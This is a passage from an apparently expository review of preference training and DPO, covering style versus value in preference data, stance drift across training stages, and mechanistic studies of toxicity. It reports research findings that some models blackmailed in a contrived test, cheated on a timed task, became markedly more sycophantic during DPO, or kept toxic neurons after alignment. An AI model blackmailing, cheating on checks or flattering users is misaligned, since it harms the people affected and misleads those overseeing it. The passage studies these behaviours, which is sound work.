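The cancellation is exact only for the first step, and only if the style part is the same in every pair. Yamamoto and Kawahara's QuALITY data mix multiple-choice and free-text answers, which have different templates and lengths. The style parts still nearly cancel because the share of factually wrong answers is almost equal in the two formats (33.4% and 33.6%). The length of rejected answers also varies within each format, and longer answers have a larger style part because the margin sums over tokens. Removing the average style difference also doesn't remove any correlation between style and accuracy across pairs.

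Preference training did change the models' style. On QuALITY, the average answer had 28 words before training, 15 after plain DPO and 200 at the best checkpoint of the style-debiased version. The longer answers usually recalled part of the story before choosing an option, which probably helped the model choose correctly, so some of the accuracy gain may come from the change in format. Training on swapped pairs also discouraged the models from ending answers the way the reference answers did, and early versions repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Leaving the end-of-answer token out of the calculation reduced the repetition but did not eliminate it.

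Whether a difference counts as fact or style also depends on how the judge is set up. When the judge compared only the two answers, it found a factual difference in about 11% of the multiple-choice pairs. When it also had the source article and a stricter scoring rule, it found one in about 33%. Many pairs that first seemed to differ in style turned out to differ about a character's motives or the cause of an event.

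Yamamoto and Kawahara studied facts, and sorting the pairs would be harder for values. A judge can check a document to see which club a footballer played for, but a judge comparing two answers about assisted dying has to decide whether a hedge is politeness or weaker advice. If the judge mistakes a difference in values for one of style, swapping the pair would train the model towards the value the raters rejected.

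### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose a different remedy. They add ties to the data, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, and pick the winner of each tie at random. Winners and losers then have the same spurious features on average, so the ties don't push the model towards any style. But they do penalize a strong preference for either answer, since it will be wrong half the time.

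In the simplified model, adding ties reduces the weight on style to at most α times its previous size, where α is the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture. This assumes that style differences are independent and vary equally in ties and ordinary pairs. With 30% ordinary pairs, the style weight falls by at least 70%. Ties add no penalty on causal features, because both answers in a tie share the same causal features. Adding ties reduces the influence of style but doesn't cancel it, whereas swapping can cancel it on average but relies on the style parts being equal.

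In an experiment with language models, the task was to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better, while details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby merely accompanied the better choice during training. Moya and colleagues then removed this correlation or reversed it:

| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
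|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Before the correlations changed, the two models were practically indistinguishable. Evaluating a model on data like its training pairs therefore cannot show whether it has learned the intended standard or something that usually accompanies it.

Ties are easy to construct for invented hotels but much harder for ordinary conversations. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about this research, a reader objected that developers cannot observe whether an answer is good, only whether it looks good after careful inspection. A respondent accepted this limit, saying that ties based on careful judgements can reduce the influence of superficial judgements but can't correct errors in the careful ones.

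Adding tied pairs can also make ordinary DPO worse at translation and summarization, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found. Variants of DPO that assign a probability to a tie avoided this decline. Two translations of similar overall quality can differ in substance, with one more accurate and the other more fluent, so labelling such pairs at random may discourage the model from learning useful distinctions as well as spurious ones.

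### What people's choices favour

How much this matters in practice depends on what the chosen answers in real datasets have in common. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) examined 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena and the users' votes. For each pair of answers, they had a Gemini model identify which one showed more of a given trait. They then calculated a "strength" score for the trait by multiplying its agreement with the votes, corrected for chance, by the share of pairs in which the two answers differ on that trait.

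With chance agreement set at one half, this equals the share of pairs in which the preferred answer shows more of the trait, minus the share in which it shows less. It is therefore the average difference μ for a feature scored +1, 0 or −1, and the first DPO step in the simplified model responds to μ.

| Trait of the preferred answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | +0.17 |
| More verbose | +0.16 |
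| More factually correct | +0.11 |
| More confident statements | +0.10 |
| More concise | −0.09 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 |

Formatting and length differ more on average than factual correctness does. These are correlations, and a longer answer may win because it contains more useful information. The last two rows concern decisions and claims, so the votes don't depend only on style. The scores in those rows are small partly because few conversations call for a refusal. A trait that matters in only 5% of pairs can't score above 0.05 or below -0.05, even if raters always choose the same way when it arises.

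The strength of style preferences also varies with the type of rater. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,000 pairs, each judged by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. The preference for verbose answers measured 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert judgements, 0.37 in both non-expert sets and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The preference for structured formatting rose from 0.22 among experts to 0.29 for the model. Developers who replace human raters with a language model may therefore get training pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers differ more in verbosity and formatting.

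Raters' written explanations also show how little a preference label reveals. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer 2, a dataset in which raters explain their choices. A user writes the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and both answers ask for clarification. The rater objected to the tone of one answer, because its request to rephrase "in English" seemed dismissive. The preferred answer is also longer and names the words it doesn't understand, so from the label alone one might conclude that the rater wanted more detail. DPO receives the pair without the explanation and trains on the extra length as well as the politeness.

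Bell and colleagues compared such explanations with statements from PRISM, a survey in which people described the principles they thought AI should follow. They counted how often each source used words associated with six themes:

| Theme | Reasons for choices (HelpSteer 2) | Stated principles (PRISM) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Direct | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Safe | 2.5% | 10.7% |
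| Ethical | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Fair | 0.7% | 11.5% |

Safety, ethics and fairness were four to sixteen times as common in the PRISM survey. Tone was also much more common there, so the difference isn't simply that people cite values in surveys and style when choosing between answers. The tasks also differed, since PRISM participants stated general principles while HelpSteer 2 raters compared two particular answers.

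One explanation, from Bell and colleagues, is that a standard a model already follows seldom comes up when people compare its answers. If both answers are polite, lawful and free of prejudice, a rater has to choose between them on other grounds. Pairs sampled from aligned models may therefore contain little information about the values those models have already learned. Some values are also rare in public data. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* searched six preference datasets for pairs with a clear value gap and had to drop some of the values on its list for lack of examples.

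Values are scarce in the data, but DPO may still be able to teach them. Bell and colleagues trained two copies of a base model, Mistral-7B, to follow different lists of principles. One list came only from HelpSteer 2 preference labels. The other combined principles from the raters' explanations with principles from the PRISM survey. An AI judge applied each list to create preference pairs for DPO. On 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of the first model's answers and 11% of the second's. The two models' MMLU scores were almost the same, at 62.1% and 62.4%. The principles also guided an earlier stage in which each model criticized and revised its answers, so DPO may account for only part of the difference. The experiment also doesn't show whether an already aligned model would change as much.

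### Following the value or the surface feature

The Deep Value Benchmark of Ashkinaze and colleagues tests whether a language model follows a value or a surface feature when the two always coincide in the examples. In one case, a user choosing between AI tools for reviewing contracts always picks the one that adapts to its users and tries to avoid harming anyone over the one that behaves consistently and corrects its past errors. The model then has to predict the user's choice when the tool that avoids harm is consistent and the tool that corrects its errors is adaptive.

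The below-chance average of 30% comes from more than 100,000 predictions by models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, whose individual rates ranged from 23% to 40%. In three of five comparisons within a model family, the larger model followed the value less often. Increasing the number of examples to 40 made almost no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average to 25%, and the models' reasoning often mentioned the surface features. An explicit instruction to generalize from the underlying value raised the average only to 33%.

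Models followed the value of tradition in 51% of cases and universalism in 42%, and did worst on fidelity and self-improvement. They did well on a separate task that named the values behind the options, so much of the difficulty seems to be inferring a value from someone's choices.

The examples support both explanations equally, so a prediction based on the surface feature isn't strictly a mistake. Someone who always picks adaptive tools may just like adaptive tools. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the perfect overlap as a worst case that real preferences would rarely match. The low rate therefore measures a tendency to favour the more visible explanation when the evidence supports both.

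The models only predicted a user's choices from examples in a prompt, so the result suggests what preference training might do but doesn't measure it. DPO applies many small updates from thousands of pairs, and it could favour values more or less than these models did. Ashkinaze and colleagues leave training on such data to future work.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) report the closest comparison that trains the weights in *Selective Tie Learning*. They ran DPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small released aligned model, with pairs in which the safe answer always won. They inserted emojis into both answers, and the safe answer usually had more than the other in training but fewer at test. The training data also included ties that paired a safe answer containing emojis with the same answer without them.

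With 500 randomly selected ties, the model reached 59.3% accuracy on the reversed pairs, so it still ranked the unsafe answer higher in about four out of ten. Accuracy rose to 68.4% with the 500 ties on which a model trained without ties had the strongest preferences. Both answers in a tie are equally safe, so ties carry no information about safety. The improvement therefore suggests that emojis caused some of the errors, though a model this small may also have trouble recognizing unsafe answers. A model that ranks an unsafe answer higher would not necessarily write one.

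## Which training stage sets a model's stances

Comparing two finished models' stances on a question like immigration can show that they differ but not when the difference arose. Bhatia and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout SFT and preference optimization and measured each one's stances. They concluded that SFT largely sets a model's values and that preference optimization on popular datasets does little to change them. Their figures show a less clear pattern, and a second experiment, in which the two answers in each preference pair took opposite sides, produced some of the largest changes of stance in the study.

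### Measuring stances during training

The questions come from the PRISM survey, whose participants wrote 8,100 value-related prompts for AI models. Bhatia and colleagues reworded statements as questions, grouped the prompts by topic and dropped those that did not call for judgement. They kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics, 550 in all. One asks whether "we" should close the gates and stop immigration.

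Every checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o then read each answer and assigned probabilities to three stances: support, neutral and oppose. Averaging these over all answers on a topic T gives the model's stance distribution:

v_θ(T)_s = average over questions x in T and answers y of p(s | x, y, T)

A model with the distribution (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) on immigration supports it in 60% of its answers, is neutral in 30% and opposes it in 10%.

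Two metrics describe how this distribution changes between checkpoints t and t′. Drift magnitude is the change in the probability of one stance:

M_s(t, t′) = v_θ,t′(T)_s − v_θ,t(T)_s

Drift time is the share of training steps that pass before a stance comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.09 means a stance had almost finished changing within the first tenth of training. The metric is not very informative for a stance that barely moves, since an early checkpoint will probably fall within the interval.

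The scoring seems reasonably reliable. GPT-4o agreed with human judgement on a sample of 100 answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the same label in 93% of 25,000 cases. But with only 50 questions per topic, the confidence interval around a stance probability can be as wide as ±0.14, so small shifts are weak evidence.

Some topic labels are also ambiguous. GPT-4o classified answers by whether they support "family and relationship values", and a defence of traditional marriage could count as support even if the label was meant to cover non-traditional families. The label "racism" is ambiguous too, because an answer that treats racism as a serious issue neither supports nor opposes it in the ordinary sense.

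### What supervised fine-tuning does

Bhatia and colleagues started with four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each on one of two datasets, WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, while Alpaca contains synthetic instructions answered by an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

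Training on WildChat made the models much more neutral. In the paper's main example, Llama-3-3B on immigration, the probability of a neutral stance rose by 0.38. On abortion it rose by 0.73, with support falling by 0.30 and opposition by 0.43. Averaged over the 11 topics, it rose by between 0.30 and 0.41 for the four models. Most of these changes had a drift time of 0.09, about when the first checkpoint was saved, so they may have happened earlier.

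SFT on Alpaca raised the models' support only slightly, by an average of 0.03 to 0.08, and support for the death penalty fell in all four models. The evidence that SFT strongly sets a model's stances therefore comes mainly from WildChat.

Neither WildChat nor Alpaca was designed to teach values. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which often refused to answer or take sides, and that Alpaca reflects the tendency of synthetic data to be agreeable. If so, SFT copied stances from an existing assistant. Text-davinci-003, which generated Alpaca's responses, had been trained with RLHF, so some of what appears here as an effect of SFT may come from another model's preference training.

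### Preference training on ordinary data

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models with DPO, SimPO or proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness.

The paper describes the resulting changes as minimal. The table below compares the shifts from UltraFeedback with the earlier shifts from SFT on WildChat. All of them appear to be for Llama-3-3B.

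| Topic | Stance | SFT | Then PPO | Then DPO | Then SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.30 | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | Neutral | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Abortion | Oppose | −0.43 | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | −0.12 | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | Neutral | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Immigration | Oppose | −0.26 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
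| Climate change | Support | −0.03 | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate change | Neutral | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Climate change | Oppose | −0.21 | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

The description fits the results on abortion, where SFT moved the model several times as far as any of the three preference-training methods did afterwards, but not those on climate change. There, SimPO reduced neutrality by 0.24, almost exactly as much as SFT had raised it, and PPO reversed about 70% of the rise.

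SimPO did more than restore the base model's stances. Over the two stages combined, neutrality on climate action returned to its base-model level, while support rose by 0.24 and opposition fell by 0.24. SimPO also raised support by more than SFT on Alpaca had, by 0.27 against 0.10 on climate change and 0.18 against 0.15 on immigration. However, Alpaca's effect is measured from the base model, and SimPO's from a model that WildChat had already made neutral.

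The paper's text also says that DPO caused slightly more change than the other two methods. This is true for abortion, the topic it illustrates with a graph, but SimPO changed the model's stance most on immigration and climate change, and DPO changed it least on climate change.

DPO also raised opposition to immigration and climate action by 0.10 each, while PPO and SimPO raised support. With 50 questions, a shift of 0.10 could be noise, but the gap between DPO and SimPO on climate change is less likely to be. All three methods used the same preference data, so the stances in that data cannot be the only cause of the shifts.

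### The value gap in common datasets

To explain the small shifts, Bhatia and colleagues looked at the value gap, which is the difference between the values expressed in the chosen and rejected answers. They searched the preference datasets for conversations similar to their 550 questions and had GPT-4o classify each one's stance. In both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected answers had similar stance distributions, and the pairs often differed only in style or tone.

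DPO's first step responds only to average differences between the preferred and rejected answers, so preference data don't push the model either way on immigration if both groups support it equally often.

However, equal averages can hide a pattern within the pairs. Suppose the chosen answer always matches the user's apparent view on immigration and the rejected answer always opposes it. Both groups then have the same overall stance distribution, but the pairs consistently train the model to agree with the user. Measuring the gap topic by topic would miss this.

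A small value gap also does not explain the shifts on climate change. They might be a side effect of training on style. If raters or scoring models favour confident, informative answers, training could make the model less likely to begin by saying it has no opinions, and its answer may then take a side. If this conjecture is right, preference pairs with no difference in stance can still change the stances a model expresses.

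### Training on opposed answers

For the next experiment, Bhatia and colleagues built preference pairs with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF that related to the 11 topics, and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. When asked how to handle violent criminals, for example, the model defended the death penalty as a deterrent in one answer and rejected it as irreversible in the other. Because the same model wrote both answers, they differ much less in style than ordinary preference pairs.

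They then trained two versions of each model. One received the supporting answers as chosen and the opposing answers as rejected, and the other received the same pairs with the labels swapped. These are the average changes in the trained stance over all 11 topics, calculated from the paper's figures for each topic:

| Starting model (SFT on WildChat) | Method | Change in support when trained to support | Change in opposition when trained to oppose |
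|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3-3B | DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| Llama-3-3B | SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | PPO | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | DPO | +0.44 | +0.23 |
| Qwen3-4B | SimPO | +0.15 | 0.00 |

DPO substantially shifted both models' stances in both directions. On abortion, Llama-3-3B's support rose by 0.84 in one run and its opposition rose by 0.90 in the other. The two runs started from the same checkpoint and used the same text. They used less than a sixth as many pairs as the UltraFeedback run, so the larger shifts come from the pairs' content, not longer training.

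The two Llama models scored 55.5% and 54.8% on MMLU, compared with 54.1% before DPO. A knowledge benchmark would therefore give almost no sign that one model's answers now support abortion rights and the other's oppose them.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already leans towards and only partly shifts it towards others. They cite immigration, where Llama-3-3B moved by 0.53 when trained to support and 0.46 when trained to oppose. (The text labels the second figure as a change in support. According to the appendix, it is the rise in opposition, and support fell by 0.06.)

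The appendix supports their conclusion for Qwen3-4B but not for Llama-3-3B, whose average shift was slightly larger towards opposition. They also write that the model did not adopt opposition as its dominant stance. That may be true of immigration, but on five other topics (abortion, the death penalty, economic policy, gender equality and climate change) Llama-3-3B's probability of opposition rose by more than 0.5, so it must have ended above 0.5.

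The results for racism and family values were odd, probably because of how the topics were labelled. Training Llama-3-3B on answers written to oppose racism raised its measured support for "racism" by 0.18. Training towards traditional families, which the dataset counts as opposition, raised measured support for "family and relationship values" by the same amount. These topics lower DPO's averages, but this doesn't show that DPO failed to change the model's answers.

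### Why the three methods differ

The KL penalty alone can't explain why PPO changed the models so much less than DPO did. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to this penalty, and a stronger penalty did reduce the shifts when they varied it. But DPO's loss is derived from an objective with the same kind of penalty, and its coefficient in these experiments was 0.1, twice PPO's 0.05.

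The methods also used different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The rate for DPO was 0.00001, 20 times the 0.0000005 used for PPO and SimPO. Each value follows published recommendations for that method, so the comparison shows what developers would get with typical settings, but not how the losses would compare at the same learning rate.

PPO is also at a disadvantage in this experiment because it learns from answers that the model itself writes, and a model that almost always stays neutral seldom writes an opposing answer for the reward model to score highly. DPO does not have this problem, because every preference pair already contains an opposing answer.

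Results for the models fine-tuned on Alpaca, which were less neutral, fit this explanation. Training them towards opposition with PPO raised opposition by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.27 for DPO. PPO used the same low learning rate here, so a low rate does not by itself prevent large shifts. But these results need confirmation, because the appendix prints identical drift magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B on every topic, so at least one set must be a copying error. If either set is right, the paper's statement that PPO largely preserves the stances from SFT holds only for the WildChat models.

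Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the margin γ explained SimPO's results, but the shifts stayed much the same when they varied it. The lower learning rate is a more likely cause.

A small training effect could also explain why SimPO changed support but hardly changed opposition. If a model supports a policy in 20% of its answers and opposes it in 2%, and training multiplies the odds of the preferred stance by 2.7, support would rise from 20% to 40%, but opposition only from 2% to 5%. The same change in the odds produces a much larger rise in percentage points for a stance that was already fairly common.

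This also explains Qwen3-4B's DPO results better than the paper's claim that DPO's gradient is strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. That claim is wrong because all pairs start with equal weight in the DPO loss, and unlikely tokens produce larger gradients than likely ones.

### The role of β in DPO

The paper also states that a smaller β in DPO reduces drift by keeping the model closer to the reference policy, and that an experiment with different β values confirmed this. This is the opposite of the usual interpretation, which the paper follows for PPO, reporting that a large β keeps the model near its starting point and a small β allows more change.

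DPO's loss supports the usual interpretation. For a pair with margin Δ, the loss pushes the margin upwards with a force of

β · σ(−βΔ)

The factor σ(−βΔ) starts at 0.5 and falls as the margin Δ grows. By the time it reaches 0.05, when βΔ is about 2.9, the preference pair has little further influence on training. This happens at a margin of about 5.9 when β = 0.5 and about 29 when β = 0.1, so a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference policy before the pair loses most of its influence.

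Early in training, a smaller β can reduce drift instead of increasing it. The gradient includes β as a multiplier, so with plain gradient descent a smaller β makes the first steps smaller. A short run could then end with less drift, even though a longer one would end with more. Optimizers such as Adam rescale gradients and remove most of this effect. If a smaller β did reduce drift in these experiments, the length of training or the optimizer would have to explain it, because a smaller β weakens the objective's penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

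The difference matters considerably to developers in practice. By the usual reasoning, lowering β to preserve a model's stances would loosen the constraint.

### Whether neutrality is a value or a manner

Most of the measured effect of SFT is a move towards neutrality, so whether SFT sets values depends on what that move means. The paper's sample answers suggest that the move covers two different things.

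Before tuning, Qwen3-4B answered that immigration should not be stopped, because it enriches communities and contributes to the economy. After SFT on WildChat, it denied having opinions and gave arguments for both sides without recommending either. The tuning therefore changed what the model recommended.

After SFT on WildChat, Llama-3-8B's answer about gender identity in schools also began with a denial that it had personal opinions, but it went on to say that schools are responsible for an inclusive environment, "which includes teaching about different gender identities". The base model's answer had supported the same position, so in this answer the disclaimer changed the style but not the advice.

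Preference training can also change the wording without changing the stance. After DPO on answers that support immigration, Qwen3-4B's sample answer to the immigration question no longer mentioned being an AI, but it still listed arguments for both sides and recommended neither. Across the 50 questions, the same training raised average support for immigration by 0.56, so this one answer is weak evidence of the overall effect.

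The stance distribution can't reliably separate these cases, because it depends on how GPT-4o weighs a disclaimer against the advice that follows. It also shifts a lot when a model that used to argue for each side half the time starts to present both sides every time, even though the model had no overall leaning before or after.

Researchers could also have each checkpoint advise a legislator who has to vote, and compare the advice before and after SFT. If a model that had become neutral still recommended the same votes as the base model, SFT would have taught it to withhold its view. If the recommendations changed too, SFT would have altered the standards behind them. Learning to withhold a view would also be a change in values, but in a different value from the one the topic label names.

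### Other measurements of the DPO stage

The developers of the open OLMo models publish checkpoints from after each of three training stages (SFT, DPO and the final reinforcement learning), so other researchers can measure what DPO changed in a complete, realistic training process.

Two such studies found little change. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested OLMo 2 1B on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped one. The rate was 59.1% after SFT, 59.9% after DPO and 59.4% at the last reinforcement learning checkpoint the paper lists, although DPO raised the model's score on a set of science questions from 36.0% to 40.2%. However, the bias test compares the probabilities of prewritten sentences, and a model's advice can change without much change in those probabilities.

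*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted prospect theory, a psychological model of decisions under risk, to OLMo 3 models' choices between risky options. It found no systematic variation due to DPO or reinforcement learning, although some fitted parameters changed considerably in one version of the task.

Sycophancy is a clear exception. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and remained high through reinforcement learning. Half of the 250,000 preference pairs the paper describes followed the delta learning recipe, with chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. GPT judged the other half. Training on the delta learning pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the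 GPT-judged pairs alone.

Agreeing with a user who is wrong puts approval ahead of accuracy, so this counts as a change in a value under the working definition. The change came from data that the developers used to train a real model. The title describes the data as neutral, which suggests that preference pairs can teach agreement even when they are not about agreement. A topic-by-topic search for opposed stances would probably find no value gap in such pairs.

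Comparing successive checkpoints has a weakness, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by varying the order of the stages. Its models go through SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, or SFT followed by both in either order. Earlier stages normally use balanced data, so that most models enter the final stage without a strong preference for either of two groups. This design can show whether DPO changes a model less because of the method or because it usually comes late.

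Pretraining also contributes to a model's stances, and Bhatia and colleagues leave it out. Tice and colleagues found that the effects of pretraining text about AI on a model's alignment weakened during post-training but did not disappear.

### Gemini with and without the later stages

The largest models in this kind of comparison are Google's. In 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only SFT with Gemini's own data, and compared the results with the production models. The production models had also gone through reinforcement learning and any other later stages. The evaluations covered a wide range of behaviour:

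- **Dilemmas.** The models faced single-prompt alignment dilemmas. An automated rater judged how often they made the wrong decision and how often they noticed that they were in a test.
- **Constraint violations.** ODCV, a published benchmark, tests whether AI agents break constraints while pursuing a goal.
- **Refusals.** One measure counted unsafe answers to harmful requests, and another counted refusals of harmless requests that only look harmful.
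- **Cheating.** The models had to speed up a program whose running time was measured by a script they could not edit, and a rater looked for attempts to cheat.
- **Ordinary use.** Raters searched the models' reasoning and answers to 50,000 anonymized user prompts for unwanted behaviours. Many of the cases they flagged were probably false alarms.

Google DeepMind's researchers called the two versions' scores "remarkably similar" across the evaluations. They had not expected this, and concluded that pretraining and SFT together seem to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. They warned against applying the finding to other model families and said it might not hold for future versions of Gemini.

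One reader of the post asked whether "SFT" included training a model to imitate its own answers under a special system prompt, a method that can include a lot of deliberate value training. Another asked how a model with only pretraining would score, since without that comparison we can't tell how much of the result comes from pretraining and how much from SFT. A third suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective, or that the tests didn't measure the properties it changes. If so, the result is evidence about Google's training more than about reinforcement learning in general.

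The comparison bears only indirectly on offline preference training, because the stages it leaves out include reinforcement learning and it doesn't isolate a step like DPO. The evaluations also measure safety behaviour and honesty in carrying out tasks, not positions on contested questions. Still, like the WildChat results, it shows that a model can acquire most of its measured dispositions before the stage that developers associate with preferences.

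### Why filtering the SFT data often fails

In a follow-up, Google DeepMind researchers reported that filtering out SFT examples that display an unwanted behaviour often works surprisingly badly, even though it ought to help if SFT causes the behaviour. They tried to find out why.

After SFT, Gemini 3 Flash expressed distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. OLMo 3 showed none of these traits after its own SFT, though it may have avoided blackmail only because it was not capable enough to notice the opportunity.

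The researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data, changing the source of the answers each time. One run used OLMo's original training answers, which came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Others used answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

The model doubted the date and engaged in blackmail when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but largely did neither when trained on OLMo's original answers. Students tended to score higher on these two traits when their teachers did. The choice of teacher made little difference to distress, which decreased when Gemini's prompts were replaced with OLMo's.

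The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible for each trait. For doubts about the date, they picked the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only these prompts was enough to produce the doubts, and replacing only these answers with OLMo's was enough to remove them. The same was true for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

Dropping the same prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect on either trait. The remaining answers evidently contained enough of the teacher's general behaviour to bring the traits back. Milder examples may have escaped the filter, or the model may have inferred from the other answers what kind of assistant it was supposed to be. The researchers could not tell which. Blackmail spread especially easily, increasing when Gemini supplied the answers to just 89 safety prompts that one of the models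 had refused, less than 1% of the data.

They interpret the blackmail as a consequence of Gemini's readiness to play roles, which makes it hard to classify as a matter of values or style. Willingness to adopt a character looks like style, but in this scenario it determined whether the model threatened someone. The results are preliminary, and all concern SFT.

A teacher model may have acquired a trait through reinforcement learning or preference training, and its answers can pass that trait to a student during SFT. The researchers expect that once a teacher has a desired behaviour, for instance from reinforcement learning, transferring it to later models will be easier. This complicates the question of which stage sets a model's values, because comparing the student before and after its own preference training would make SFT look like the source of the trait.

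The difference between dropping and replacing answers may also matter for the design of preference data. When a bad example is dropped, the model's response to that prompt depends on what it learned from the rest of the data, whereas a replacement shows it what to do on the same prompt. A preference pair shows it both what to do and which answer to avoid. That would fit the large effect of the 9,453 opposed pairs, but nobody has yet tested whether such pairs remove inherited traits like these more reliably than filtering does.

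## What changes inside the model

Stance measurements can show that a model's answers changed, but not what changed inside the model. Several groups have looked for this in the weights and activations. The best-known early study concluded that DPO leaves a model able to write toxic text but teaches it to avoid doing so. A later paper argues more broadly that DPO teaches models to act as if they held values without believing in them.

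### Toxic directions that survive DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, ran DPO on two base models, GPT-2 medium and Llama 2 7B. For each token, such a model passes a list of numbers, x, from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to it. Many of these additions come from units called neurons. Neuron i compares x with its own input pattern k_i, and the match determines how much it adds of a fixed output direction u_i:

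addition by neuron i = m_i · u_i,  with m_i = f(k_i · x)

The function f lets strong matches through and reduces poor ones to almost nothing. The result, m_i, is the neuron's activation.

To locate toxicity in GPT-2, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer's activations to distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones, with 94% accuracy. They picked the 128 neurons whose output directions were most similar to the probe's. Many of these neurons make swear words or insults more likely. Subtracting the probe's direction from the model's activations while it generated text lowered an automatic toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, so the direction affects how toxic the text is.

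The preference pairs for DPO were continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the chosen continuations normally and the rejected ones while the researchers steered it in the toxic direction. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 in GPT-2 and from 0.359 to 0.138 in Llama 2.

The weights hardly changed. Every set of weights, including the toxic neurons', had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original (1 means an identical direction). In GPT-2, small changes across the earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in x, which then matched the toxic neurons' input patterns less well. Llama 2's neurons also have a gate, an extra factor that scales their output, and after DPO this factor was smaller for the toxic neurons.

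Lee and colleagues also restored GPT-2's toxicity after DPO by multiplying the input patterns of seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its original level, so these neurons can still make the output toxic. But the same change would presumably also make the model more toxic before DPO, so the result does not show that DPO's own effect was reversed. In Llama 2, reactivating toxic neurons restored only about half of the lost toxicity.

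Toxicity is an awkward test case for whether preference training changes values or only style, because the toxicity score doesn't distinguish swearing from threats and insults, which have content of their own. Given the opening "Holy", GPT-2 originally continued with a swear word and praise for a book. After DPO, it continued with "cow" and praise for a book, so only the style changed.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

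Avoiding a small set of toxic neurons accounted for only part of the reduction in toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, ran DPO on four base models with the same kind of pairs. They then took each original model and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different classifier, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

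| Base model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The four groups contain every neuron whose contribution moved away from the toxic direction during DPO, between 52% and 58% of all neurons. Some add less of a toxic direction than before. Others add more of an opposite direction, which the earlier account left out. Changing all of them came close to DPO's effect in two models and exceeded it in the other two. This result is partly due to selection, because the test leaves out the nearly half of all neurons that moved slightly towards toxicity during DPO.

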